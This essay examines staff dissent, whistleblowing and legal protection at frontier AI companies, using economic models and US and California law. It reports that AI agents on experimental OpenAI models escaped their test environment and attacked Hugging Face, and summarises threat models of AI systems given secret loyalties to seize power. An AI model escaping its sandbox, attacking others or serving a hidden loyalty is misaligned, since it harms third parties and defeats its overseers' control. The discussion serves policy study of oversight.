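# Employee dissent, whistleblowing and loyalty at frontier AI companies

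## Staff dissent at AI companies and the three roles of government

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and xAI and Meta compete with them. Dissent is any open disagreement by their staff with what the employer does, inside or outside the company. Whistleblowing is the narrower act of reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's employer to someone able to act on it, whether inside the company, at a public body or in public. For example, a researcher who argues that the company should turn down a military contract is dissenting, while one who reports that it skipped a promised safety test is whistleblowing. Whistleblower laws protect certain kinds of report but do little for someone who only disagrees with the company's strategy.

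Much of the recent dispute concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked the platform. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack.

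### Forms of dissent

Internal objection means reporting a problem to a manager, an executive or an official channel, such as a hotline or a board committee. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

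Refusal is declining to carry out an instruction or to work on a project. Fortune (2026) reported that staff at Google DeepMind's UK offices have asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and that their union's campaign includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Asking for a right to refuse is weaker evidence that staff are willing to refuse than an actual refusal would be.

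Employees can resign silently or with a public message. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a long post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two colleagues who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly confirmed some of Coxon's assertions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Their posts are also dissent, and arguably riskier, since both could still lose their jobs.

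Employees who sign a collective letter share the risk with the other signers. In February 2026, after the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, Google and OpenAI staff signed one titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their own leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers, and Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. A letter with many signers is not always a sign of dissent, however. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Senior executives signed it too, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,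 OpenAI, and Meta*, so other employees took little risk in signing.

A report to a public body reaches someone with legal powers. In 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's secrecy terms (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

The remaining form of dissent is leaking to the press. In August 2025 Reuters reported, based on an anonymous Meta employee's disclosure, that an internal policy let chatbots engage children "romantically or sensually". Meta then revised the policy. The example comes from *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. The cases were selected by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders. AIWI concluded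 that anonymous disclosure had become far more common than named disclosure, but the collection can't show how common it is because AIWI chose the cases. Some of the sources were also government officials, not company staff.

### Why insiders matter

Outsiders see only the finished model and what the company publishes about it, not the training runs, test results or security failures along the way. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, shows how much they can miss. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. During those weeks, only people inside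 OpenAI could have raised an alarm. But staff cannot report problems that nobody is monitoring, and OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it.

Published information fills little of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on how much they disclose. Their average score was 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. Some facts about testing have reached the public only through leaks. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days, according to AIWI's collection.

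In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from AIWI, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that employees are much better placed to detect AI risks than any regulator would be. They cite a finding that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is an imperfect comparison because it is already a crime, while many of the harms that AI staff worry about break no law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This breaks a promise and may be dangerous, but it may not violate any statute.

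A disclosure is protected when its subject, recipient and form meet a law's conditions, which makes it unlawful to retaliate against the person who made it through dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm. General anti-retaliation laws in the US states often apply only when the reported conduct breaks some other state law, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Reasonable belief, the standard that Ganz and Koch recommend, protects an honest and sensible reporter who gets the facts wrong, but it does not help someone who correctly reports a danger that no law covers.

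### What ties staff to the employer

Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning the employer can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained to supervisors about the safety of its Grok chatbot. He says this happened shortly before he was due to present his concerns to the leadership. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the claim, which is one side's account.

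Dismissed employees lose more than a salary, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set period of service. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Coxon resigned after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. Giving up those shares makes his warning more credible, though he still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer. Shares that have already vested may have the opposite effect, by giving employees the money to leave. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

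Contracts restrict what employees may say during and after their employment. Confidentiality terms cover company information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid current or former employees from criticising the company. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep shares they had already earned, but it has since removed that policy, according to The Information. Companies also look for leakers. AIWI's collection includes a report, from a single anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out who had seen the information in a news story.

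Still, employers have real secrets to protect. Descriptions of a security flaw can help an attacker, and rivals would pay a great deal for training methods. Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took trade secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI. A company that reacts sharply when employees take documents is not necessarily trying to hide a danger.

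Many staff in the US are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on an employer's sponsorship. Ganz and Koch write that workers who are dismissed lose their visas. In practice, they usually have a short time to find another sponsor, but this helps little if they also need to stay in the country to fight a legal claim.

Employees who leave may struggle to find another employer, since only a handful of companies do this work and the people who run them know one another. The field's small size also gives the most sought-after researchers power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a few of them. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions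 to what it was seeing in its own technology. Contractors who label training data don't have the researchers' leverage, and Ganz and Koch argue that whistleblower law should cover contractors explicitly.

Belief in the mission is the least tangible tie to an employer. Loyalty is attachment to an employer, its mission or one's country that makes a person slower to leave, and it can encourage or suppress objection. Coxon described Anthropic staff as understanding the risks well but "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who believes this will see resigning as handing the work to worse people, but may also object fiercely from inside when the company seems to betray the purpose that justified joining it.

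### Government as regulator, customer and partner

A government may regulate a frontier AI company, buy from it and work alongside it, sometimes all at the same time. Each relationship changes who can hear an employee's concern and what the company could lose if it is raised. The effects described below are plausible, and some would counteract others.

As regulator, government writes rules, receives reports and brings cases. If a statute requires a safety test, an employee who reports that the company skipped it is reporting a violation of the law, not just of company policy. An agency with investigative powers can act on that report, but only if it can understand it. Its ability to act matters because, according to Ganz and Koch, the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. The rules may also fail to cover a case. Constantin noted, for example, that European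 rules might not apply to the model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack.

Regulation could also make staff less likely to raise concerns. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. In a case like that, an internal email warning of poor monitoring becomes evidence against the company, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage staff from writing one. Some employees may also assume that watching for danger is now the inspector's job.

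When government is a customer of an AI company, it can make dissent by the company's staff either safer or harder. Bommasani and colleagues note that public-sector whistleblower protections, which are generally stronger, may extend to a private company's employees when government buys AI from it. Public contracts can also allow a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it and receives a share of the money recovered. But a large customer can also punish a company. According to AIWI, a senior Pentagon official threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in the 2026 dispute over the company's limits on military use, which involved a $200 million contract. Under such a threat, staff who oppose a sale may seem to endanger their colleagues' livelihoods or to be disloyal to their country. Anthropic's leaders were themselves resisting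 the government, however, so an employee there could object to the government while remaining loyal to the company.

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged chief executive Sundar Pichai in April 2026 to refuse classified defence work. According to The Next Web, more than 580 employees eventually signed the letter, including 20 directors and vice presidents, and the company went ahead with the deal. Staff who see this happen could conclude that objecting is pointless, or that a letter is not forceful enough.

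As a partner, the government tests models jointly with companies, appoints their people to advisory posts and grants security clearances, which are official permissions to see classified information. This work puts staff in regular contact with people outside the company who understand the technology, which may make it easier to raise concerns. A clearance also lets an employee discuss a classified problem with officials entitled to hear it. But the government can withdraw a clearance that the employee needs to do the job, so the government as well as the employer has power over that person's career. Officials who depend on a company's cooperation may also be reluctant to hear bad news about it.

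Partnership can also include private evaluators. In September 2026 OpenAI signed a White House accord whose four commitments included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Two days later it fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two fellow advocates. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The timing alone does not show which account is right. The researchers also warned that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing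 AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). They were predicting a chilling effect, in which other staff stay silent after seeing someone punished. This can happen even when the company had good grounds, if colleagues can no longer tell which conversations with outsiders are safe.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can directly observe how willing staff are to speak up, and each kind of evidence about it has its own weakness. Theories of voice and silence identify possible causes, but most are based on ordinary workplaces. Statutes show what protection exists on paper but reveal little about whether staff know of it or trust it. Company policies have the same limit, and the company writes them; OpenAI (2026) presents its own as protecting employees' right to raise safety issues. Surveys ask staff directly, but people with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and people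 afraid of exposure may be less likely to.

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher randomly assigns participants to conditions, but those participants risk a small payment rather than a career. Records from finance, aviation, nuclear power and defence involve real careers and many more cases than there are from AI companies, under laws and professional customs that AI companies mostly lack. The AI cases are the closest match, but they are few and recent, and the parties often dispute the facts. They are also the most biased sample, because an employee who noticed a problem and kept quiet leaves no case to study.

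## Theories of when staff speak up, refuse, leave or stay silent

Staff who see a problem can object, refuse to take part, resign or keep quiet. Economists and sociologists have modelled these choices, mostly with ordinary firms, crowds and governments in mind. Their models help explain why well-informed people at an AI company might say nothing.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) sets out the best-known framework, which deals with how a declining organisation finds out that it is getting worse and recovers. Its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Exit is quick and private, but managers learn little from it except that someone has left. They can learn what is wrong from voice, but complaining takes effort, and people who complain have to go on dealing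 with those they complained about.

Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railways stayed inefficient even as lorries took their business, although competition should have forced them to improve. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, while public money covered the lost revenue. Safety researchers at an AI company are in a similar position. They know most about the risks and can easily find other work, so the company may lose its best-informed critics first.

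Managers may be glad to see critics leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that the people in charge of a "lazy monopoly" may want to create "some limited opportunities for exit" for those whose voice is uncomfortable. An AI company could do this by offering a troublesome researcher generous terms to leave. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms went further by making it expensive for departing staff to criticize the company.

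Hirschman concluded that the possibility of exit makes people less willing to use voice but makes their voice more effective when they do. A manager has more reason to listen to someone who might resign than to someone who has nowhere else to go, so the most persuasive critic is someone who could leave but would prefer to stay.

In Hirschman's account, loyal members who are dissatisfied put off leaving because they expect that they or others can put things right. The delay gives them time to try, so this kind of loyalty encourages objection. But if loyalty becomes so strong that nobody would ever leave, managers can ignore the objections.

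Hirschman noted that leaving an organisation does not protect people from its failures when those failures harm everyone. A researcher who resigns from a company building dangerous AI is still exposed to the danger, unlike a customer who escapes a bad brand of car by no longer buying it. The researcher may stay for fear that things would get worse without them, and this reason grows stronger as the potential harm increases. Hirschman's example was the US officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts and could discount them in advance, while feeling that they had heard both sides. Jacob Coxon's description of Anthropic staff who believe that no rival would act as responsibly fits the same pattern. Their belief may be correct, but it is hard to test from inside because nobody sees what the company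 would have done without them.

Hirschman's framework has gaps because he wrote mainly about customers and members, who don't usually risk their income by complaining, and less about people who neither leave nor object. He also treated voice as a burden, and later accepted that he had underrated it, since some people value taking part for its own sake.

### A model of the decision to report

A simple model makes the employee's choice more exact. Suppose that an engineer has found that the company skipped a safety test. Reporting it is worthwhile, from the engineer's own point of view, when

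pV + D > q(1 − s)L

Here p is the chance that the report gets the problem fixed, and V is what a fix is worth to the engineer, measured by the most they would pay for it. D is the value of having acted at all, such as a clear conscience, and can be negative if reporting feels like betrayal. L is what the engineer stands to lose through retaliation, q is the chance of retaliation, and s is the chance that the law later restores the whole loss.

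Suppose an engineer has $2 million at stake, mostly in unvested shares, and faces a 40% chance of retaliation. Without any protection, the expected loss is 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million. If the law restores everything to those who win their claims, but only one claim in four succeeds, the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.75 × $2 million, or $0.6 million. Anonymity that lowers the chance of retaliation to 10% reduces it to $0.2 million. Without anonymity, three claims in four would have to succeed to reduce the expected loss by as much.

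Whether to report depends on V as well as on expected loss. If the engineer cares about the safety problem as much as about the money, V is also $2 million. For that V and a D of zero, the last column of the table gives the lowest chance of success at which reporting is worthwhile.

| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Chance that the law restores the loss | Expected loss | Chance of success needed |
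|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40% | 0% | $0.8 million | 40% |
| Law that succeeds in one claim in four | 40% | 25% | $0.6 million | 30% |
| Anonymity | 10% | 0% | $0.2 million | 10% |
| Law and anonymity together | 10% | 25% | $0.15 million | 7.5% |

Investigators can't easily question an anonymous source and may give the report less weight. Anonymity can still be the better choice. If the chance of success were 35% for a named report and 15% for an anonymous one, the engineer without legal protection would report anonymously but not by name. The last row of the table is optimistic, because an employee who claims retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew who made the report.

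Expected losses also understate how much people fear losing nearly everything. Suppose the engineer's total wealth is $2.5 million, including the $2 million at risk, and that each halving of that wealth would hurt equally. The engineer would then give up about $1.2 million for sure to avoid the 40% gamble, well above the expected loss of $0.8 million. The figure falls to about $0.96 million with the law in place and about $0.37 million with anonymity. Real laws probably help less, since a claim can take years and the engineer has to pay rent and perhaps lawyers in the meantime.

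The model so far has only one witness. If several people know about the skipped test, each may hope that another will report it, a problem that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose that one report is sure to fix the problem, that the fix is worth $2 million to every witness, and that anyone who reports expects to lose $0.8 million. If there are two witnesses who cannot consult each other, each reports with a probability of 60% in equilibrium, and there is a 16% chance that nobody does. With ten witnesses, each reports with a probability of only about 10%, and the chance that nobody does rises to 36%. A problem can therefore be less likely to be reported when a whole team knows about it than when only two people do.

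### How government changes the terms

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI company staff, so the figures here only illustrate how each role of government could tip the decision.

Reporting to a regulator with legal powers raises p. If a complaint to managers has a 20% chance of success and one to a regulator that can demand documents has a 50% chance, the engineer in the example would report to the regulator even without protection. A safety rule can also raise s by turning a disagreement into a protected disclosure. But a company that faces a large fine has more reason to find and punish the source. If the chance of retaliation rose to 60%, the expected loss would be $1.2 million, and even a 50% chance of success would no longer justify the risk.

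A government contract can increase both how much an engineer could lose by speaking up and the chance of losing it. An engineer who loses a security clearance as well as a job may be shut out of a whole line of work. If that adds $1 million to the possible loss, bringing it to $3 million, a 40% chance of retaliation means an expected loss of $1.2 million. Secrecy rules also limit whom the engineer may lawfully tell, and the employer may gain a powerful ally in an agency that wants the system delivered on time.

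A government contract may make it easier for employees to report defects in a product but harder for them to object to its purpose. An agency that has paid for a reliable system has good reason to want to hear about its failures, and an employee who brings a qui tam suit can also gain a share of any money recovered. The agency has little reason to welcome a complaint about a use it asked for, such as surveillance.

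Partnership mainly affects the recipient of the report. Officials who test models alongside the company understand the subject, which raises p, but they may have designed the test that the employee says was inadequate. They may also accidentally reveal the employee's name. Suppose an anonymous reporter faces a 10% chance of retaliation, which rises to 40% if the company learns the name. If there is a 25% chance that the official reveals it, the overall chance of retaliation becomes 17.5%, and the expected loss rises from $0.2 million to $0.35 million. The employee could avoid the problem by going to an office that isn't involved in the joint work, provided that someone there understands the report.

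### Open letters and thresholds

Each additional signer makes an open letter safer to sign, so the presence of others encourages people to act, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) analysed such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He also applied the idea to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, an employee on a sponsored visa or with mostly unvested shares would probably have a higher threshold than a wealthy senior researcher.

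Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds differ by only one person's threshold, yet an observer would call the first a crowd of radicals and the second a group of solid citizens with one troublemaker.

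Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when r = F(r). A small change in the spread of thresholds can greatly change how many people join. If 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the process stops at about six people or fewer when the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2, but almost everyone joins when it is just above that value.

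The number of signatures on a letter is therefore a poor measure of how many staff agree with it. A letter with six signers might come from a company with six dissenters or from one with hundreds who were each waiting for a few more people to sign. A long list can also mislead if signing carries almost no risk, as with the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

The organisers of a letter can change how many people sign without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose they collect names in secret and promise to publish only if all 100 people sign. In the crowd that produced a single rioter, everyone's threshold is 99 or lower, so each person would act if the other 99 did. All 100 could therefore sign under the conditional promise, whereas an open list would have stalled after one name. In practice the organisers would choose a lower target, and signers would have to trust them to keep an unsuccessful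 list secret.

Employers can also influence this process. If a dismissal raises every threshold in the first crowd by one, nobody has a threshold of 0 any more, so nobody signs the letter. This chilling effect requires no change in what staff believe about the issue. But a dismissal that colleagues think unjust may anger them and lower their thresholds, so the model alone is not enough to predict whether a particular firing will discourage or encourage signing.

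Cascades can surprise the people who take part in them. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), described how people avoid trouble by publicly expressing views they do not hold, which he called preference falsification. If most staff privately oppose a contract but praise it in meetings, each of them will underestimate how many colleagues would sign a letter against it. Kuran used the idea to explain why almost nobody, dissidents included, foresaw how quickly Eastern Europe's communist governments would fall in 1989. Preference falsification can also exaggerate dissent, since someone who supports military work may sign a protest letter to fit in on a team where most people criticise it.

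Threshold models treat every signature as equal, which is unrealistic. A junior employee deciding whether to sign the Google letter of April 2026 might well have found one director's name more reassuring than ten from peers. The models also explain only how many people join. A cascade can gather many names without changing the decision, as happened at Google.

### Intimidation and what reports reveal

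A manager who expects to be reported may try to prevent it with threats. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with three parties. A principal, such as a board or regulator, wants to stop misconduct by an agent, such as a manager. The principal relies on a monitor, here an employee who sees what the manager does but cannot prove it. The manager can credibly threaten to retaliate against the employee if the principal intervenes.

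If the board investigates whenever the employee reports and never otherwise, the manager can infer from any investigation that the employee has reported. The manager can therefore threaten to punish the employee if an investigation occurs. If the threat works, the employee stays silent, the board doesn't investigate, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that principals (here, the board) who respond too readily to reports "shut down communication channels".

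The proposed remedy is to make an investigation a weaker sign that someone reported. For example, the board might investigate 80% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one. If the manager initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the employee will report, an investigation raises that estimate only to 40%, because many investigations now start without a report. To keep the threat of punishment credible, the manager must sometimes punish an employee who stayed silent. Intimidation can therefore hurt the manager, who loses a useful colleague and may face a lawsuit.

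This protection requires the board to pay for investigations that nobody asked for and to leave one report in five uninvestigated. Employees who learn that the board sometimes ignores reports may conclude that reporting is pointless, the deterrent that Ganz and Koch rank first. Of the two measures, frequent random audits are probably better, because they hide the source without requiring the board to ignore anyone. They work less well in small teams. If only three people knew about a skipped test and investigators ask about it on their first day, the manager will suspect those three people, whatever the official policy.

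Intimidation also makes the number of reports hard to interpret. A department with no complaints may be well run, or its manager may have frightened everyone. If complaints rise after a company opens a safer channel, staff may be reporting old problems they had kept quiet about, while misconduct has stayed the same or fallen. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal can still use unverifiable reports to judge whether a policy works, but only with a design that accounts for how the policy itself affects what people are willing to report. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about misconduct at an AI company from its yearly total of concerns alone.

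Reports can also lose their value when accusers' decisions depend on one another. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who can abuse several others, each of whom is more willing to report if others are likely to. If the punishment on conviction is large compared with the gain from the abuse, an abuser who has harmed one person becomes less willing to risk harming another. A victim can therefore infer that colleagues have probably not been abused and are less likely to report, which makes the victim hesitate. Someone who has not been abused may expect that others have been, and become more willing to accuse too. In the extreme case, the reports carry almost no information and abuse is common. Pei and Strulovici propose reducing the punishment as one remedy.

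The result fits a case where a manager at an AI company privately presses one researcher at a time to change a test result. It fits less well when a whole team can see the failed test in shared records, because if one person knows about the failure, colleagues are more likely to know too.

### Refusal as a check on power

Staff who refuse to work on a project can affect it directly by withholding labour it needs, whereas reporting works by informing someone else. The effect of a refusal depends on how easily the employer can find someone else to do the work, and staff can rarely refuse anonymously.

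In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders' dependence on other people's labour has limited their power throughout history. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and enough of them can stop an abuse of power by refusing to take part. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. The argument applies to heads of government and military commanders, and also to executives of AI companies, who might be the first to control such systems.

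The paper describes several ways the danger could grow. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone with access to training could make a model secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve the public or the company. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade or carry out cyberattacks on a scale its opponents could not match.

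The more employees an illegal project needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse and expose it. As a rough illustration, suppose that a project needs 20 engineers and that each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If AI systems do most of the work and the project needs only three engineers, that chance rises to about 73%, and if AI systems do all of the work, there are no engineers who could refuse.

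The calculation overstates the strength of the human check in some respects. Leaders do not choose their helpers at random. If they can find 20 engineers who each have only a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is 67%, even without automation. Refusals are also not independent, because people watch what their colleagues do. And a single refusal has little effect if the leader can replace the person who refuses. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in. In August 1991, by contrast, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

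There is little evidence from AI companies. The Google staff who objected to classified work signed a letter and, judging by the signatures, kept working. The "research strikes" proposed at Google DeepMind would test the theory more directly. Automation would weaken both the threat of such a strike and the threat of resignation, which makes voice effective in Hirschman's account.

Staff may not lose influence steadily as AI takes over their work. While AI does only part of it, the few people who can still train and check the systems may become harder to replace, and so gain influence. But they would also be better paid and easier for executives to select for loyalty. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, or for how long.

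Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose making AI systems part of the safeguard against a coup. Developers would train models to refuse to help with one, and auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties. Such a refusal could be more dependable than a frightened employee's, since a model has no salary to lose and can apply the same rule in every copy. But people have to write the rule, and someone with enough access could remove it, so the scheme would still rely on the staff who train and audit the models, and on their willingness to report an executive who ordered a secret change.

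### The case for deference

Staff who can refuse work can also block legitimate decisions. Voters choose governments, and courts and legislatures can overrule them, but nobody elects the engineers at an AI company. If a few hundred engineers could decide which defence programmes go ahead, they would hold the kind of unaccountable power that Davidson and colleagues want to prevent. Staff may also lack secret information that would change their minds, and they tend to resemble one another more than the public.

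The case for deferring to the employer is that managers answer to owners, a board and the law, and that employees agreed to do the work when they took the job. An executive who releases a model over a researcher's objection may have weighed advice from other experts whom the researcher never met. Delaying the release may also help a less careful rival. A company cannot function if every lawful decision needs everyone's consent.

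When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the most mistaken of them may decide the outcome. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 people know about a harmless project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If any one of them can stop it, there is a 64% chance that someone will. The curse is a much stronger objection to sabotage or publishing technical secrets than to reporting, because a regulator can check a false alarm and drop it.

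The form of refusal matters for the same reason. An employee who asks to move to other work leaves the decision with the government or the company, which can assign somebody else. Employees who refuse together in order to stop the project are claiming a say in the decision, so they need a stronger justification. Even so, an elected government's authority to set policy does not normally oblige a particular company to sell to the government or a particular person to do the work. Staff who supported Anthropic's limits on military use could accept Congress's authority to set surveillance policy and still not want to build surveillance tools.

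The case for deference also depends on how well the institutions receiving it function. Voters and legislators cannot correct a decision they don't know about, and a board cannot weigh a test result that managers have hidden from it. An employee who reports such a fact to a body entitled to hear it helps legitimate authority work, even if the people currently exercising that authority object. The case for deference is weakest when an order is unlawful or would disable the means of correcting it, for example by rigging an election or giving a model a secret loyalty to one official. Most disputes at AI companies are much less clear. An employee who thinks a safety test was too short, or a military contract unwise, may be right and still have no good claim to override the people responsible for the decision.

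## What whistleblower law covers at AI companies

Whether the law protects an employee who reports a danger depends on where they work, what their job is and whom they tell. In most of the United States, it also depends on whether the danger involves a violation of law. To compare the rules, suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California believes a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. Managers plan to release it without testing for this, and no law requires them to run the test. The engineer wants to warn the authorities without losing their job.

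### Laws against fraud and lawbreaking

The US has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers at private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries, state statutes and court decisions. A few of the industry statutes, including one for railway workers, protect people who report hazards as well as crimes, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

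Two financial laws cover some AI company staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, fraud against shareholders or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, according to Bloomberg. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewards people whose information leads to large SEC penalties, and gives them double back pay if their employer retaliates. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who report to the SEC from retaliation. Neither law would help the engineer unless the company had misled investors, for example by falsely telling them it tested every model for biological risks.

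Dodd-Frank also led to SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC, including through secrecy agreements. A company can break the rule by imposing such an agreement, even if nobody stays silent because of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The OpenAI employees who complained to the SEC in 2024 relied on this rule, but it doesn't cover reports of a biological risk to a health or security agency.

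LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important protection for AI staff, since most leading AI companies are headquartered there. It protects employees who report information to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. The section applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, as Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff. This matters to safety researchers because employers elsewhere can argue that someone who flagged a danger was only doing their job, not blowing the whistle. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal.

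The engineer's company isn't breaking any law, so section 1102.5 doesn't cover a report or a refusal. A court might still find that firing the engineer violated public policy, but LawAI warns that such rulings are hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help.

The engineer also faces a risk under trade secret law. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gives officials unpublished details of a lawful model may therefore face a trade secrets claim, even if another law bars the company from firing them.

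### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, expands whistleblower protection in two ways. It creates safety duties, so more of the conduct that staff might report is illegal, and it separately protects some staff who report severe dangers.

The duties fall mainly on "large frontier developers". Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

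This partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described between breaking a safety policy and breaking the law. A large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks California law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee in the state who reports it. The engineer would therefore do well to read the framework first, because if it promises biological testing before release, the planned release is unlawful. The drawback is that this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since staff can report any firm promise the company breaks.

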